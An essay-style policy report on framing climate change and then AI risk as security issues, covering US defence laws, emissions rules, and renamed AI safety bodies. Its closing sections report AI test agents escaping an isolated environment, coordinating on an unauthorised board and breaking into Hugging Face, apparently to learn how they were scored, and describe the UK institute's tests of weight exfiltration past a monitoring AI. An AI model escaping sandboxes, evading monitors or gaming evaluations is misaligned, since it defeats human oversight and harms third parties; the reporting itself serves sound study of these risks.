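Opponents can also use an argument to support the opposite policy. On the first day of his second term, 20 January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency. He said the country's inadequate energy supply threatened its economy and security, and told federal agencies to use emergency powers to approve energy projects faster. The order defined energy to include oil, gas, coal, uranium and hydropower, but not wind or solar.

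Trump claimed the exceptional powers that securitization theory associates with security threats, and he used them to support the fuels that cause most of the warming. Biden had never done this for climate change.

The argument for energy security is older than the campaign to treat climate change as a security issue. George H. W. Bush told an audience in Houston in 1989 that growing dependence on foreign oil was against the national interest. For a time the two causes went together. When his son signed an energy law in December 2007, he presented it as a way to reduce dependence on oil and confront climate change. The two goals diverged once American companies had learned to extract large amounts of oil and gas from shale, because the country could then depend less on foreign fuel without burning less fuel overall.

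The rival argument is popular. In January 2026 Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was more important to make America energy independent or to fight climate change. Among Republicans, 75% chose energy independence, as did 31% of Democrats. Supporters of wind and solar power would reject that choice, since both can serve either aim, but the result still shows which argument wins when a politician presents them as alternatives. Energy independence was also the security message that worked best on Republicans in Gainous and Merry's experiment, so campaigners' strongest argument with Republicans was the one their opponents could most easily use.

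McLaren and Corry (2023) describe a broader version of this reversal in *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!*, whose title adapts a line associated with George H. W. Bush at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. They argue that some governments now treat the response to climate change as the danger and the warming itself as secondary. In this account, those governments are protecting a way of life that depends on cheap fossil fuel, and they see threats in people fleeing drought and floods, people who protest against oil companies and, potentially, anyone who proposes rapid emissions cuts.

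Their evidence comes from three countries:

- In the United States, state legislators proposed more than 30 bills to restrict protest in the first three months of 2021, many with direct support from the oil and gas industries.
- In Britain, the home secretary Priti Patel accused environmental protesters in 2021 of "undermining our way of life and our freedoms". A 2023 law made it a crime for protesters to lock themselves to objects or dig tunnels in order to disrupt roads, airports or oil facilities.
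- In Australia, the premier of New South Wales said that protesters who put "our way of life at risk" should have the book thrown at them.

McLaren and Corry contrast this with the original campaign. Two decades of warnings about climate and security did not lead to enforced carbon rationing or anything like it, while a few years of disruptive protest led to new criminal offences. They also expect a government that wants to protect existing habits to be drawn to solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), because it would not require anyone to drive less.

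They chose their examples to illustrate a theory and did not measure how common such language is. The British and Australian governments could reply that they were protecting commuters from blocked roads and would have treated any other group the same way. The argument is stronger for Trump's 2025 security strategy, which named "climate change" and "Net Zero" ideologies as threats to the country.

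### Exceptions in the United States and abroad

Some Republicans accepted the security case. John Warner of Virginia, a former Navy secretary, had been a firm opponent of global warming bills. In 2007 he and Joe Lieberman, who sat with the Democrats, sponsored the Climate Security Act, a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Warner said climate change fitted "squarely within" his professional focus on national security, according to Kilpatrick (2022) on the blog of the British network Rethinking Security. He accepted emissions limits as well as adaptation, which the theory of unchanged remedies would not predict. The bill failed in the Senate in June 2008, and he retired in January 2009.

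Kilpatrick also credits the security argument with helping President Obama build support for climate policy. But by her account he still could not get a law through the Senate, so he used powers he already had to regulate power plants. He may have won over military leaders and much of the public, but not Republican legislators.

Other exceptions were mostly people responsible for defence. During George W. Bush's presidency, the Pentagon commissioned a study of how abrupt climate change could upset the international order, according to Inside Climate News' *U.S. National Security Heads Turn Away from Climate Research as Threats Mount*. Trump's first defence secretary kept climate change on the military's agenda, and dozens of House Republicans voted in 2017 to keep a climate study in a defence bill. Most of these people were supporting military planning, which they could do without supporting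 any limit on emissions.

Ordinary Republicans also disagree with one another more than the averages suggest. Among those under 30, 48% told Pew Research Center in 2026 that the federal government was doing too little, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. Pew has found similar differences between age groups before, but it is too early to say whether the younger Republicans will keep their views as they get older. Among all Republicans, 54% wanted the United States to take part in international efforts on climate change, perhaps because the question named no cost.

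Heninger points out that several countries in Europe and East Asia have avoided a split as deep as the American one. Security and health messages probably contributed little to this. In Britain the issue had a prominent supporter on the right from the start. Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister who had trained as a chemist, warned about the greenhouse effect in a 1988 speech to the Royal Society. Her party later supported the Climate Change Act of 2008, which a Labour government introduced to set binding emissions targets.

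That agreement has since weakened. In October 2025 the Conservatives, by then in opposition, promised to repeal the Act.

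## What policies did the security and health arguments produce?

An argument that leaves voters divided can still help pass a law, because a few dozen legislators may be enough to decide a vote. The security argument seems to have saved a small measure this way in the US House of Representatives in July 2017. The health argument led to much larger promised cuts in emissions, but through the courts and the EPA rather than Congress, which passed its biggest climate law for other reasons.

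### Climate change in the defence acts

Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, added a climate provision to the annual defence authorisation bill, in which Congress sets military policy. The provision called climate change a "direct threat" to national security, according to Axios' *Dozens of Republicans side with Dems on climate vote*, and required the Pentagon to study the effects on its bases and operations over the next 20 years. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed deleting it.

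The House rejected Perry's amendment on 13 July by 234 votes to 185, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2018* (2017). The 234 were 188 Democrats and 46 Republicans, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *House Votes Down Amendments to Decouple Military from Climate Policy*. Four in five of the Republicans who voted supported the amendment, and it would have passed if the other 46 had too.

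Neither side wanted to discuss the science. In the debate, printed in full in the Congressional Record, Perry said he was "not here to debate climate change" and argued that commanders should concentrate on enemies such as North Korea and Islamic State. Langevin replied that the study would not deal with the causes of climate change, emissions targets or green energy goals. Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who supported him, said, "This is about a report. Let's get the information." Eight years later, Tulsi Gabbard gave much the same reason as Perry for leaving climate change out of the intelligence agencies' threat assessment.

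Another vote that afternoon suggests how much the narrow wording mattered. Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, proposed barring the Pentagon from buying alternative energy unless it matched conventional energy on cost and capability. The Pentagon opposed the proposal, and other opponents argued that using a variety of fuels saves soldiers' lives. It failed 218 to 203, but it got 18 more votes than the attempt to cancel the study. Buck could also appeal to thrift, which may explain some of the difference.

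The vote on Langevin's provision is probably the best evidence that the security argument changed a result in Congress. When the House passed a bill to cap national emissions in 2009, only eight Republicans supported it, and the Senate never voted on it. But this comparison makes the security argument look stronger than it was, because the Pentagon study that Langevin's provision required cost about $329,000, while a national cap would have affected every power company. Some of the 46 Republicans who backed the provision also had local reasons. Carlos Curbelo of Florida pointed out that most of the land in the Florida Keys, where the Navy has an air station, is no more than three feet above the sea.

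Trump signed the defence act, which included Langevin's wording, on 12 December 2017. Six days later he published a National Security Strategy that did not list climate change as a threat. In response, 106 members of Congress, including eleven Republicans, wrote to ask him to put it back. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, counts their letter as a success for the security argument and dates it to 2017, but Inside Defense (2018) dates it to 11 January 2018. Calling it a success seems generous, since Trump did not change the strategy.

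The Pentagon delivered its study in January 2019. Officials had reviewed 79 important bases and found about two thirds vulnerable to flooding now or in the future, more than half to drought and about half to wildfire, according to Fortune's *Pentagon Warns Bases Imperiled by Climate Change in Dire Report* (2019). Langevin and two other senior Democrats called the study inadequate and complained that it lacked a plan for reducing the risks and an estimate of the cost, both of which the law required (Office of Rep. Adam Smith, *Smith, Langevin, Garamendi Call on Department of Defense to Issue Revised Climate*, 2019). The armed services later named their most vulnerable bases, ten each for the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps and sixteen for the Navy.

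Congress then began to require more than studies. The defence act for 2020, which Trump also signed, required major bases to plan for climate threats. Under Biden, the 2022 act directed the Pentagon to build critical infrastructure that could recover quickly from extreme weather. None of the provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change and Adaptation* (2023) limits emissions outside the armed forces.

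Damage to military bases is a rival explanation for these later laws, since it gave legislators reason to act even if they had never heard the phrase "threat multiplier." In 2018 Hurricane Florence did about $3.6 billion of damage at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina, a month before Hurricane Michael wrecked Tyndall Air Force Base. In June 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that bases that ignored climate projections could face greater damage than expected.

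The laws have outlasted the speeches and strategies. The 2022 act defines resilience partly in terms of "extreme weather", so Pete Hegseth's staff can do much of what it calls for while obeying his 2025 ban on climate planning.

### What the Pentagon's climate money was for

Biden's Pentagon asked Congress for $3.1 billion for climate work in 2023 and $5.1 billion in 2024. The larger figure was about 0.6% of its whole budget request. The Department of Defense's *Enhancing Combat Capability* (2023) divides the 2024 request into four parts:

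| Purpose | Amount requested |
|---|---|
| Making bases more resilient and efficient | $3.66 billion |
| Research, such as hybrid vehicles and more efficient aircraft | $1.32 billion |
| Saving fuel in existing equipment | $106 million |
| War games, disaster relief and other preparation | $55 million |

The security argument doesn't account for all of this money, because some of it was ordinary spending under a new label. The money for bases included $127 million for a water treatment plant at Quantico in Virginia and $72 million for two childcare centres meant as trials of energy-efficient building. Another $45 million would pay for renewable power that the Air Force had already contracted to buy. The Pentagon also listed $654 million for energy-saving contracts, most of which officials expected to pay for themselves through lower bills.

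The Center for Climate & Security (2022) pointed out that the official 2023 figure covered very little of the military construction budget, even though any new building that follows an up-to-date code will withstand storms better.

Not all the money was for adaptation. The largest category of spending on bases was $1.06 billion for batteries, local power grids, renewable energy and efficiency, nearly twice the $554 million for "resilience improvements". Some of that $1.06 billion would have reduced emissions, but only the Pentagon's own. The armed forces used about 395,000 barrels of oil a day in 2007, roughly as much as Greece but only about 2% of American oil consumption.

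Clausen and Clausen (2010), in *Situating Climate Security*, warned that calling climate change a "threat multiplier" would lead the military to focus more on its effects than its causes. They thought the phrase was accurate but incomplete, and hoped the Pentagon would also cut its own emissions and develop cleaner technology. The Pentagon did some of both until Hegseth ended the effort.

The best case that the security argument cut emissions across the country is fuel economy standards, but those standards arose from an older worry. Congress first required them for cars in 1975, after an oil embargo by Arab producers. In December 2007 it raised them to an average of at least 35 miles per gallon by 2020. The law passed by 314 to 100 in the House and 86 to 8 in the Senate, remarkably large majorities for a measure that reduces emissions, but most members were worried about dependence on foreign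 oil rather than instability caused by warming.

### Emission standards

The health argument has a clearer causal record, because the endangerment finding obliged the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles.

The EPA issued its strictest standards for cars, pickups and vans in March 2024. It estimated that they would avoid about 7.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2055, roughly a year and a half of the country's present emissions, and bring $13 billion a year in health benefits from cleaner air. A month later it limited emissions from coal plants and new gas plants under another, similarly worded section of the Act. It expected those limits to avoid 1.38 billion tonnes by 2047 and prevent up to 1,200 early deaths in 2035.

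The deaths avoided would come mainly from reducing soot and smog, the benefit that the second *Lancet* commission had stressed.

These figures are forecasts, and an earlier forecast shows how they can mislead. In 2015 Obama's EPA adopted a plan to cut power plants' emissions to 32% below their 2005 level by 2030. It estimated that the plan would prevent up to 3,600 early deaths in 2030. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, before it took effect. Power companies still reached the 32% cut by 2019, mainly because cheap gas, wind and solar power were replacing coal. If the plan had survived, the EPA might have claimed credit for a fall in emissions that would have happened anyway.

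Vehicle standards raise a similar problem. Carmakers already had to meet the fuel economy rules, so they would have made some of the savings without the endangerment finding. Most of the benefits forecast in 2024 now depend on the courts, because the EPA repealed the vehicle standards in February 2026 and has withdrawn the limits on power plants.

The health argument was also probably unnecessary to the legal case, because the EPA's finding of harm to welfare would have obliged it to regulate even without evidence that warming makes people ill.

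### The Inflation Reduction Act

The security and health arguments contributed little to the largest climate law in American history, the Inflation Reduction Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. Democrats named it after inflation and promised lower bills and new jobs. The act provided about $370 billion for energy and climate, much of it in tax credits for clean power, electric cars and factories. The Department of Energy expected it, together with earlier measures, to bring emissions to about 40% below their 2005 level by 2030.

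No Republican in Congress voted for the Inflation Reduction Act. It passed because Democrats controlled both houses, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking a 50–50 tie in the Senate. Arguments about costs and jobs did no better at winning over Republican legislators than arguments about security or health.

Arguments about energy security did play a part in the Inflation Reduction Act. Democrats needed the vote of Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who wanted more American oil and gas as well as clean power for the sake of energy security. The act let the government lease sea areas for wind farms only if it had recently offered large areas for oil and gas drilling.

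In July 2025 Republicans used their majorities to end or shorten the tax credits for wind power, solar power and electric cars, though they left those for nuclear power and carbon capture largely alone. Much of the Inflation Reduction Act therefore lasted about three years, compared with sixteen for the endangerment finding. Some Republicans had reason to defend the credits as a source of jobs, since many of the new factories were in their districts, but only two House Republicans voted against the bill.

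### Why China worked better as a threat

Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American semiconductor factories, a week before he signed the Inflation Reduction Act. Seventeen Republican senators voted for the CHIPS Act. Its supporters argued that the United States was falling behind China. Rosenberg, a former White House and State Department official, examines that case alongside climate change in her paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

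She studies "threat politics", meaning appeals to a danger in order to persuade people. Some politicians knowingly exaggerate the danger, while others describe one they believe in, but she thinks both can lose control of the fear they stir up. She identifies five benefits that politicians hope for:

| Hoped-for benefit | China | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Uniting the public | The parties roughly agree that China is a threat | The parties disagree, even after a disaster |
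| Passing measures against the threat | The CHIPS and Science Act | The House vote on the study of bases |
| Passing loosely related measures | A 2018 law creating an agency to invest in poorer countries | Support for clean industry, partly as competition with China |
| Winning elections | In 2020 Trump and Biden each called the other weak on China | Useful mainly in Democratic primaries |
| Influencing other governments | Allies cooperated with Biden | Partners may like the words but be let down by the lack of action |

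Rosenberg sets five drawbacks against these. National unity in the face of a threat tends to be brief or to lead to bad policy. Fear of a foreign enemy can turn into racism and attacks on civil liberties at home. It can also trap the politician who started it. After President Truman warned of communism around the world, Republicans demanded that he help the Chinese nationalists too. He approved the money, although he had compared such aid to "pouring money down a rat hole". The other two drawbacks are that causes with no link to the threat lose out, and that strong language alarms both allies and rivals.

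She thinks these dangers are mostly smaller with climate change, because there is no enemy to hate and little risk that a president will have to do more than he intended. She sees a risk that time will be wasted and that people will decide the problem is too big to bother with. She also warns that attention to bases could crowd out work on other harms, such as the effect of extreme heat on workers. If so, the security and health arguments partly compete.

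Her view that climate warnings won't encourage xenophobia looks too optimistic. American intelligence officials have already treated the retired officers' forecast of more migration as a border security issue. A warning about refugees can make an audience fear the refugees, even if the speaker meant to warn about the climate.

Her comparison also can't show how much the threat itself mattered, because the CHIPS and Science Act gave money to an industry that many states wanted and, unlike the Inflation Reduction Act, did not raise taxes. Still, the contrast supports the limited claim that an appeal to danger helps most when both parties already believe in the danger. Rosenberg suggests that climate campaigners talk about economic opportunity instead. That approach has helped produce one large law, which was neither bipartisan nor lasting.

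### Emergency powers that mostly never came

Critics of securitization worried more about the security argument succeeding than failing, because success could give presidents more power and more excuse for secrecy. The law professor Maryam Jamshidi, whose work Martin discusses, prefers "human security", an approach led by civil society that puts the safety of people before that of states. She hopes it would avoid the secrecy and damage to democracy that national security policy often brings.

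In climate policy, very little of what the critics feared has happened. Biden came closest in June 2022, when he invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct and support industry, to increase the supply of solar panel parts, heat pumps and insulation. In November 2023 the government awarded $169 million under the act to heat pump factories, a modest sum by federal standards. Trump made greater use of emergency powers, in support of fossil fuels.

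The response to terrorism shows what successful securitization looks like. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush presented terrorism as a danger that justified using every tool the government had, and most Americans agreed. Congress authorised war in Afghanistan within days and war in Iraq the next year. The government set up a Department of Homeland Security and greatly expanded surveillance. Britain and Australia joined both wars and gave their police and intelligence agencies new powers. Bush's 2002 National Security Strategy barely mentioned climate change, and the main British and Australian defence papers of 2003 did not mention it.

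An equivalent response to climate change might have been a ban on trade in coal, or sanctions on countries that missed their emissions targets. None of the three governments proposed anything like that, even after all three had described climate change as a security issue in their official strategies.

Uncertainty can't explain why governments responded more forcefully to terrorism than to climate change, since nobody could predict the next terrorist attack either. Vice President Dick Cheney argued that if there was a one per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty. By that standard, the case for cutting emissions was overwhelming. But terrorists are identifiable enemies who do their damage in a day, and a government can attack them without waiting for other countries. Clausen and Clausen quote the founders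 of securitization theory, who observed in the 1990s that environmental dangers seem too remote to cause "panic politics".

Leaders' beliefs mattered too. Bush thought deep cuts in emissions would damage the American economy, but he accepted the much greater expense of the wars. The effect of his convictions is hard to separate from the effect of differences between the two threats, because he faced both at once and no comparable president made the opposite choice.

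Martin argues for a global security frame, noting that the UN Security Council can order countries to act together even when this overrides their other treaties. Martin adds that the Council has used its powers against drug trafficking and terrorism, sometimes without force. Russia's veto of the far milder 2021 climate resolution suggests that such orders are a long way off.

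## How has AI risk been recast as a security issue?

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later, British and American officials mostly talked about hackers, weapons and competition with China.

These officials had an easier job than the climate campaigners because security agencies were already responsible for some of the dangers of AI. One is misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm. A terrorist might ask a chatbot for help with a nerve agent, for example, and intelligence officers look for such people anyway. Researchers also worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. This can happen without an enemy, so it fitted badly into a security agency's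 work until July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into another company's computers.

### The case for defence readers

In November 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England, agreeing that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute the same month to test the most capable models. The Biden administration created a similar institute in the United States, and the leading companies volunteered to share details of their models with it.

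The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the argument to defence professionals in its June 2024 report *Catalyzing Crisis*. In it, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers complain that two debates, one about bias and discrimination and the other about human extinction, were drawing attention away from catastrophic risks.

Drexel and Withers sort crises by how much of a state's strength it takes to deal with them. Local authorities can handle an emergency and regional ones a disaster. A catastrophe needs the highest level of response and is unmanageable at first, while an existential risk would overwhelm every state. They advise defence readers to concentrate on catastrophes, which they consider less speculative and nearer in time than extinction. Their examples include AI-assisted biological weapons, a financial collapse set off by automated trading, and an accidental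 exchange of fire after commanders hand decisions to software.

Officials in Washington already worried about biological attacks, financial crashes and nuclear escalation. Drexel and Withers argued that AI would make each of these more likely or harder to handle, just as the retired officers had called climate change a "threat multiplier". Like the officers, they left the most contested claim to others. They also admitted that the AI systems of the time did not yet add much to catastrophic risk in any one field.

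They traced the danger to four sources: what new models can do, how they fail, how people integrate them into complex systems, and the conditions under which companies develop them. Loss of control was still part of the argument, but it appeared under technical failures, next to problems such as models breaking down in unfamiliar situations, where a hurried reader could easily miss it.

Drexel and Withers thought the most underappreciated part of the problem was that a catastrophe could well start in China, where the Communist Party was pushing AI development hard, had mishandled earlier crises and censored news of accidents. They wanted the United States to prepare for catastrophes abroad, test models more thoroughly and agree on precautions with other countries. The retired officers who described climate change as a security threat in 2007 had no country to blame for drought. With AI, the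 same evidence can support either talks with China about accidents or a race to stay ahead of it. Drexel and Withers left room for the race by warning against dwelling on worst cases at the expense of a "strategically indispensable" technology.

### Britain renames its institute

Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). The announcement came days after an international AI summit in Paris.

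The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the AI Security Institute's new name reflected its focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. It would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

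Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, Britain was giving a new reason for tests it was already running. But Michael Birtwhistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, told UKAuthority that the government seemed to be turning away from safety and towards national security.

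The press release did not mention loss of control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) cited an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament. The report warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Kyle said Britain must not ignore such risks and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. He also said that bias had never been central to the institute's work and that other parts of his department dealt with it.

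The research programme supports him on loss of control. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk. One of them, "Autonomous Systems", covers AI that takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. The institute's researchers test whether models could get round the controls on them and how inclined they are to try. They built 50 tasks to measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while doing legitimate work, without another AI noticing.

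Two more of the six areas cover AI's effects on the economy and society and its power to manipulate people. A defence ministry would not normally call either a security issue. Elsewhere on its website, the AI Security Institute still lists "the possibility of developers losing control of highly intelligent AI systems" as a risk it works on.

A Conservative government founded the British institute and Labour kept it, which suggests some durability. Its place in Whitehall changed again in July 2026. The government announced that it would abolish Kyle's old department and move AI policy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office.

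### The United States drops "safety"

Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but then gave the centre mostly national security work.

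CAISI would be the industry's main contact in government and would make voluntary agreements with developers to test their models. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick also gave it the job of comparing American models with those of adversaries and checking foreign systems for backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior". The centre would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

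Lutnick did not mention loss of control. He asked the centre to look for hidden bad behaviour that a hostile government might have planted in foreign systems, but not for bad behaviour that an American model might develop during training. The word "demonstrable" also made loss of control easy to leave out, much as Tulsi Gabbard's word "direct" had done with climate change that spring. However, an accident can suddenly make a danger demonstrable.

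The two governments kept and dropped different things. This comparison uses the announcements of 2025 and, for Britain, the research agenda as well.

| Risk | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | New team with the Home Office | Not mentioned |
| Foreign models | Tests models from any country | Looks for backdoors and foreign influence |
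| Loss of control | Kept, under "Autonomous Systems" | Not mentioned |
| Bias | Left to other officials | Not mentioned |

Paulo Carvao (2025), of Harvard Kennedy School, saw the American change as a move from managing long-term risks to putting speed and global competition first. Lutnick's words support that reading better than Kyle's do, because Kyle presented security as a reason to continue testing, while Lutnick also gave his testers the job of opposing foreign rules.

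A year later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the centre, dropped the word "safety" from the name of a consortium of companies and research groups that help it develop ways of measuring AI. The consortium began work in January 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and invited new members, and FedScoop described this as part of the same shift under Trump.

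NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said that much of the earlier work would continue, with more attention to innovation, investment and "economically beneficial adoption". Of the six planned groups, one restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security. Another has "bias" in its name, but it works with the intelligence agencies' research arm to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysis. NIST planned no separate group on loss of control.

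### China as an argument against regulation

The need to beat China had already become an argument against safety rules in California. In 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener proposed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to write safety plans and be able to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could have taken them to court. Wiener's supporters had drafted the bill in the language of security. The "critical harms" it aimed to prevent included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure.

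Opponents also appealed to security. OpenAI told Wiener that the federal government should regulate the most capable models because AI matters so much to competitiveness and national security. It said a state law could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Some investors and politicians warned more bluntly that the bill would help China catch up.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His stated reason was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them, so the China argument doesn't fully explain the veto. A year later he signed a lighter law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

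The argument works only if China is close enough behind for a delay to matter, if the rule would cause one, and if losing the lead would be worse than the accident the rule might prevent. A few weeks of compulsory testing would matter much less with a lead of a year than with a lead of a month. The argument is weakest on loss of control, because a model that escapes from a laboratory in California endangers Americans whatever China is doing. It is stronger on deliberate misuse, since American rules don't stop a foreign army from building a cyberweapon.

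The federal government has used the argument more forcefully than California's lobbyists did. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, which he presented as obstacles in a race with foreign adversaries. On 5 November 2026 the department announced a larger task force to take over that work. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it is meant to protect American leadership in AI from foreign governments and criminals, and its members will advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

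AI safety advocates have little control over how the China argument is used, just as climate advocates had little over energy independence. A voter who wants to beat China can see the appeal of developing AI faster without knowing anything about AI safety.

Some members of Congress have tried to turn the security argument back towards caution. On 22 October 2026 Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to help companies protect their models from "distillation attacks", in which outsiders copy a model's valuable abilities by studying its answers. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, Whitesides said that every month the United States keeps adversaries from stealing its progress is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs".

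That is a coherent reason to want a lead, as long as someone spends the month on safeguards, but the bill would not require anyone to do so. NIST would write voluntary standards, and companies could use the extra time to build a more powerful model.

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep its most advanced AI chips from China, though it now licenses some sales, such as those of Nvidia's H200.

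### AI agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. It ran them in what was supposed to be an isolated environment, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test scored them.

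Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

Neither company had told its agents to attack these targets, and no foreign government or criminal was involved, so the incidents fell outside the categories Lutnick had listed a year earlier. But the result looked like an ordinary cyberattack, with unauthorized access to a company's computers, and American agencies had long-standing procedures for that.

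In October NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices apply when AI agents, without instruction, undermine the rules, controls or safeguards that keep a task within bounds or preserve human oversight.

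The agencies adapted the practices from existing advice on cyberattacks. They advise developers to prepare, watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notify the government. NIST's renamed consortium also contributed through a task group on the abilities, monitoring and containment of agents. This group was not among the six the consortium had planned in July.

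None of this required the phrase "loss of control." The guidance concerns what an agent did and what its operators should do next, so a company can follow it without deciding whether AI might one day threaten humanity. Pentagon engineers can likewise strengthen a base against storms without mentioning the climate. In both cases, the practical version covers only part of the original worry. Incident response assumes that operators can still shut the system down, whereas many who signed the extinction statement feared a system that nobody could shut down.

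### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

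The same day, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). He thought the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in most official documents. Researchers had until then used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. The government now also uses the term for ordinary AI such as spam filters, which makes it harder for officials to discuss that hypothetical AI.

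The change was otherwise mostly in name. When the Marine Corps told its staff to adopt the term, it said that the rules on security, privacy and responsible use stayed the same. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, and the department said its programmes would "continue uninterrupted under the new banner", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). CAISI, which was less than three years old, took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

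On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other leaders are the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and the federal personnel office. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

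Clayton has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027. His group will also review how companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) adds that the group may recommend stronger responses only "under existing authorities", so new legislation does not seem to be planned. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

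Securitization theory would predict the decision to put an intelligence chief in charge of a civilian technology. But the theory also predicts exceptional measures against the danger, and the companies that build the technology have so far faced none.

Some of the pressure for firmer rules came from those companies. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly called for tighter regulation by the time Trump announced the force. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047 and said the federal government should regulate instead, which it has since mostly chosen not to do.

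### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in late September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, to hold regular talks about AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' nearly identical descriptions of the agreement. Both promised a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for warning each other about incidents, though the White House called the subject SI and the Chinese government called it AI.

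Days later, on 29 September, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing the technology, but the talks went ahead. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced their start in November and said the two countries expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state agency, but it quotes Bessent directly.

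Later that month Trump and Xi met again in China. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither government put this in a written statement. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

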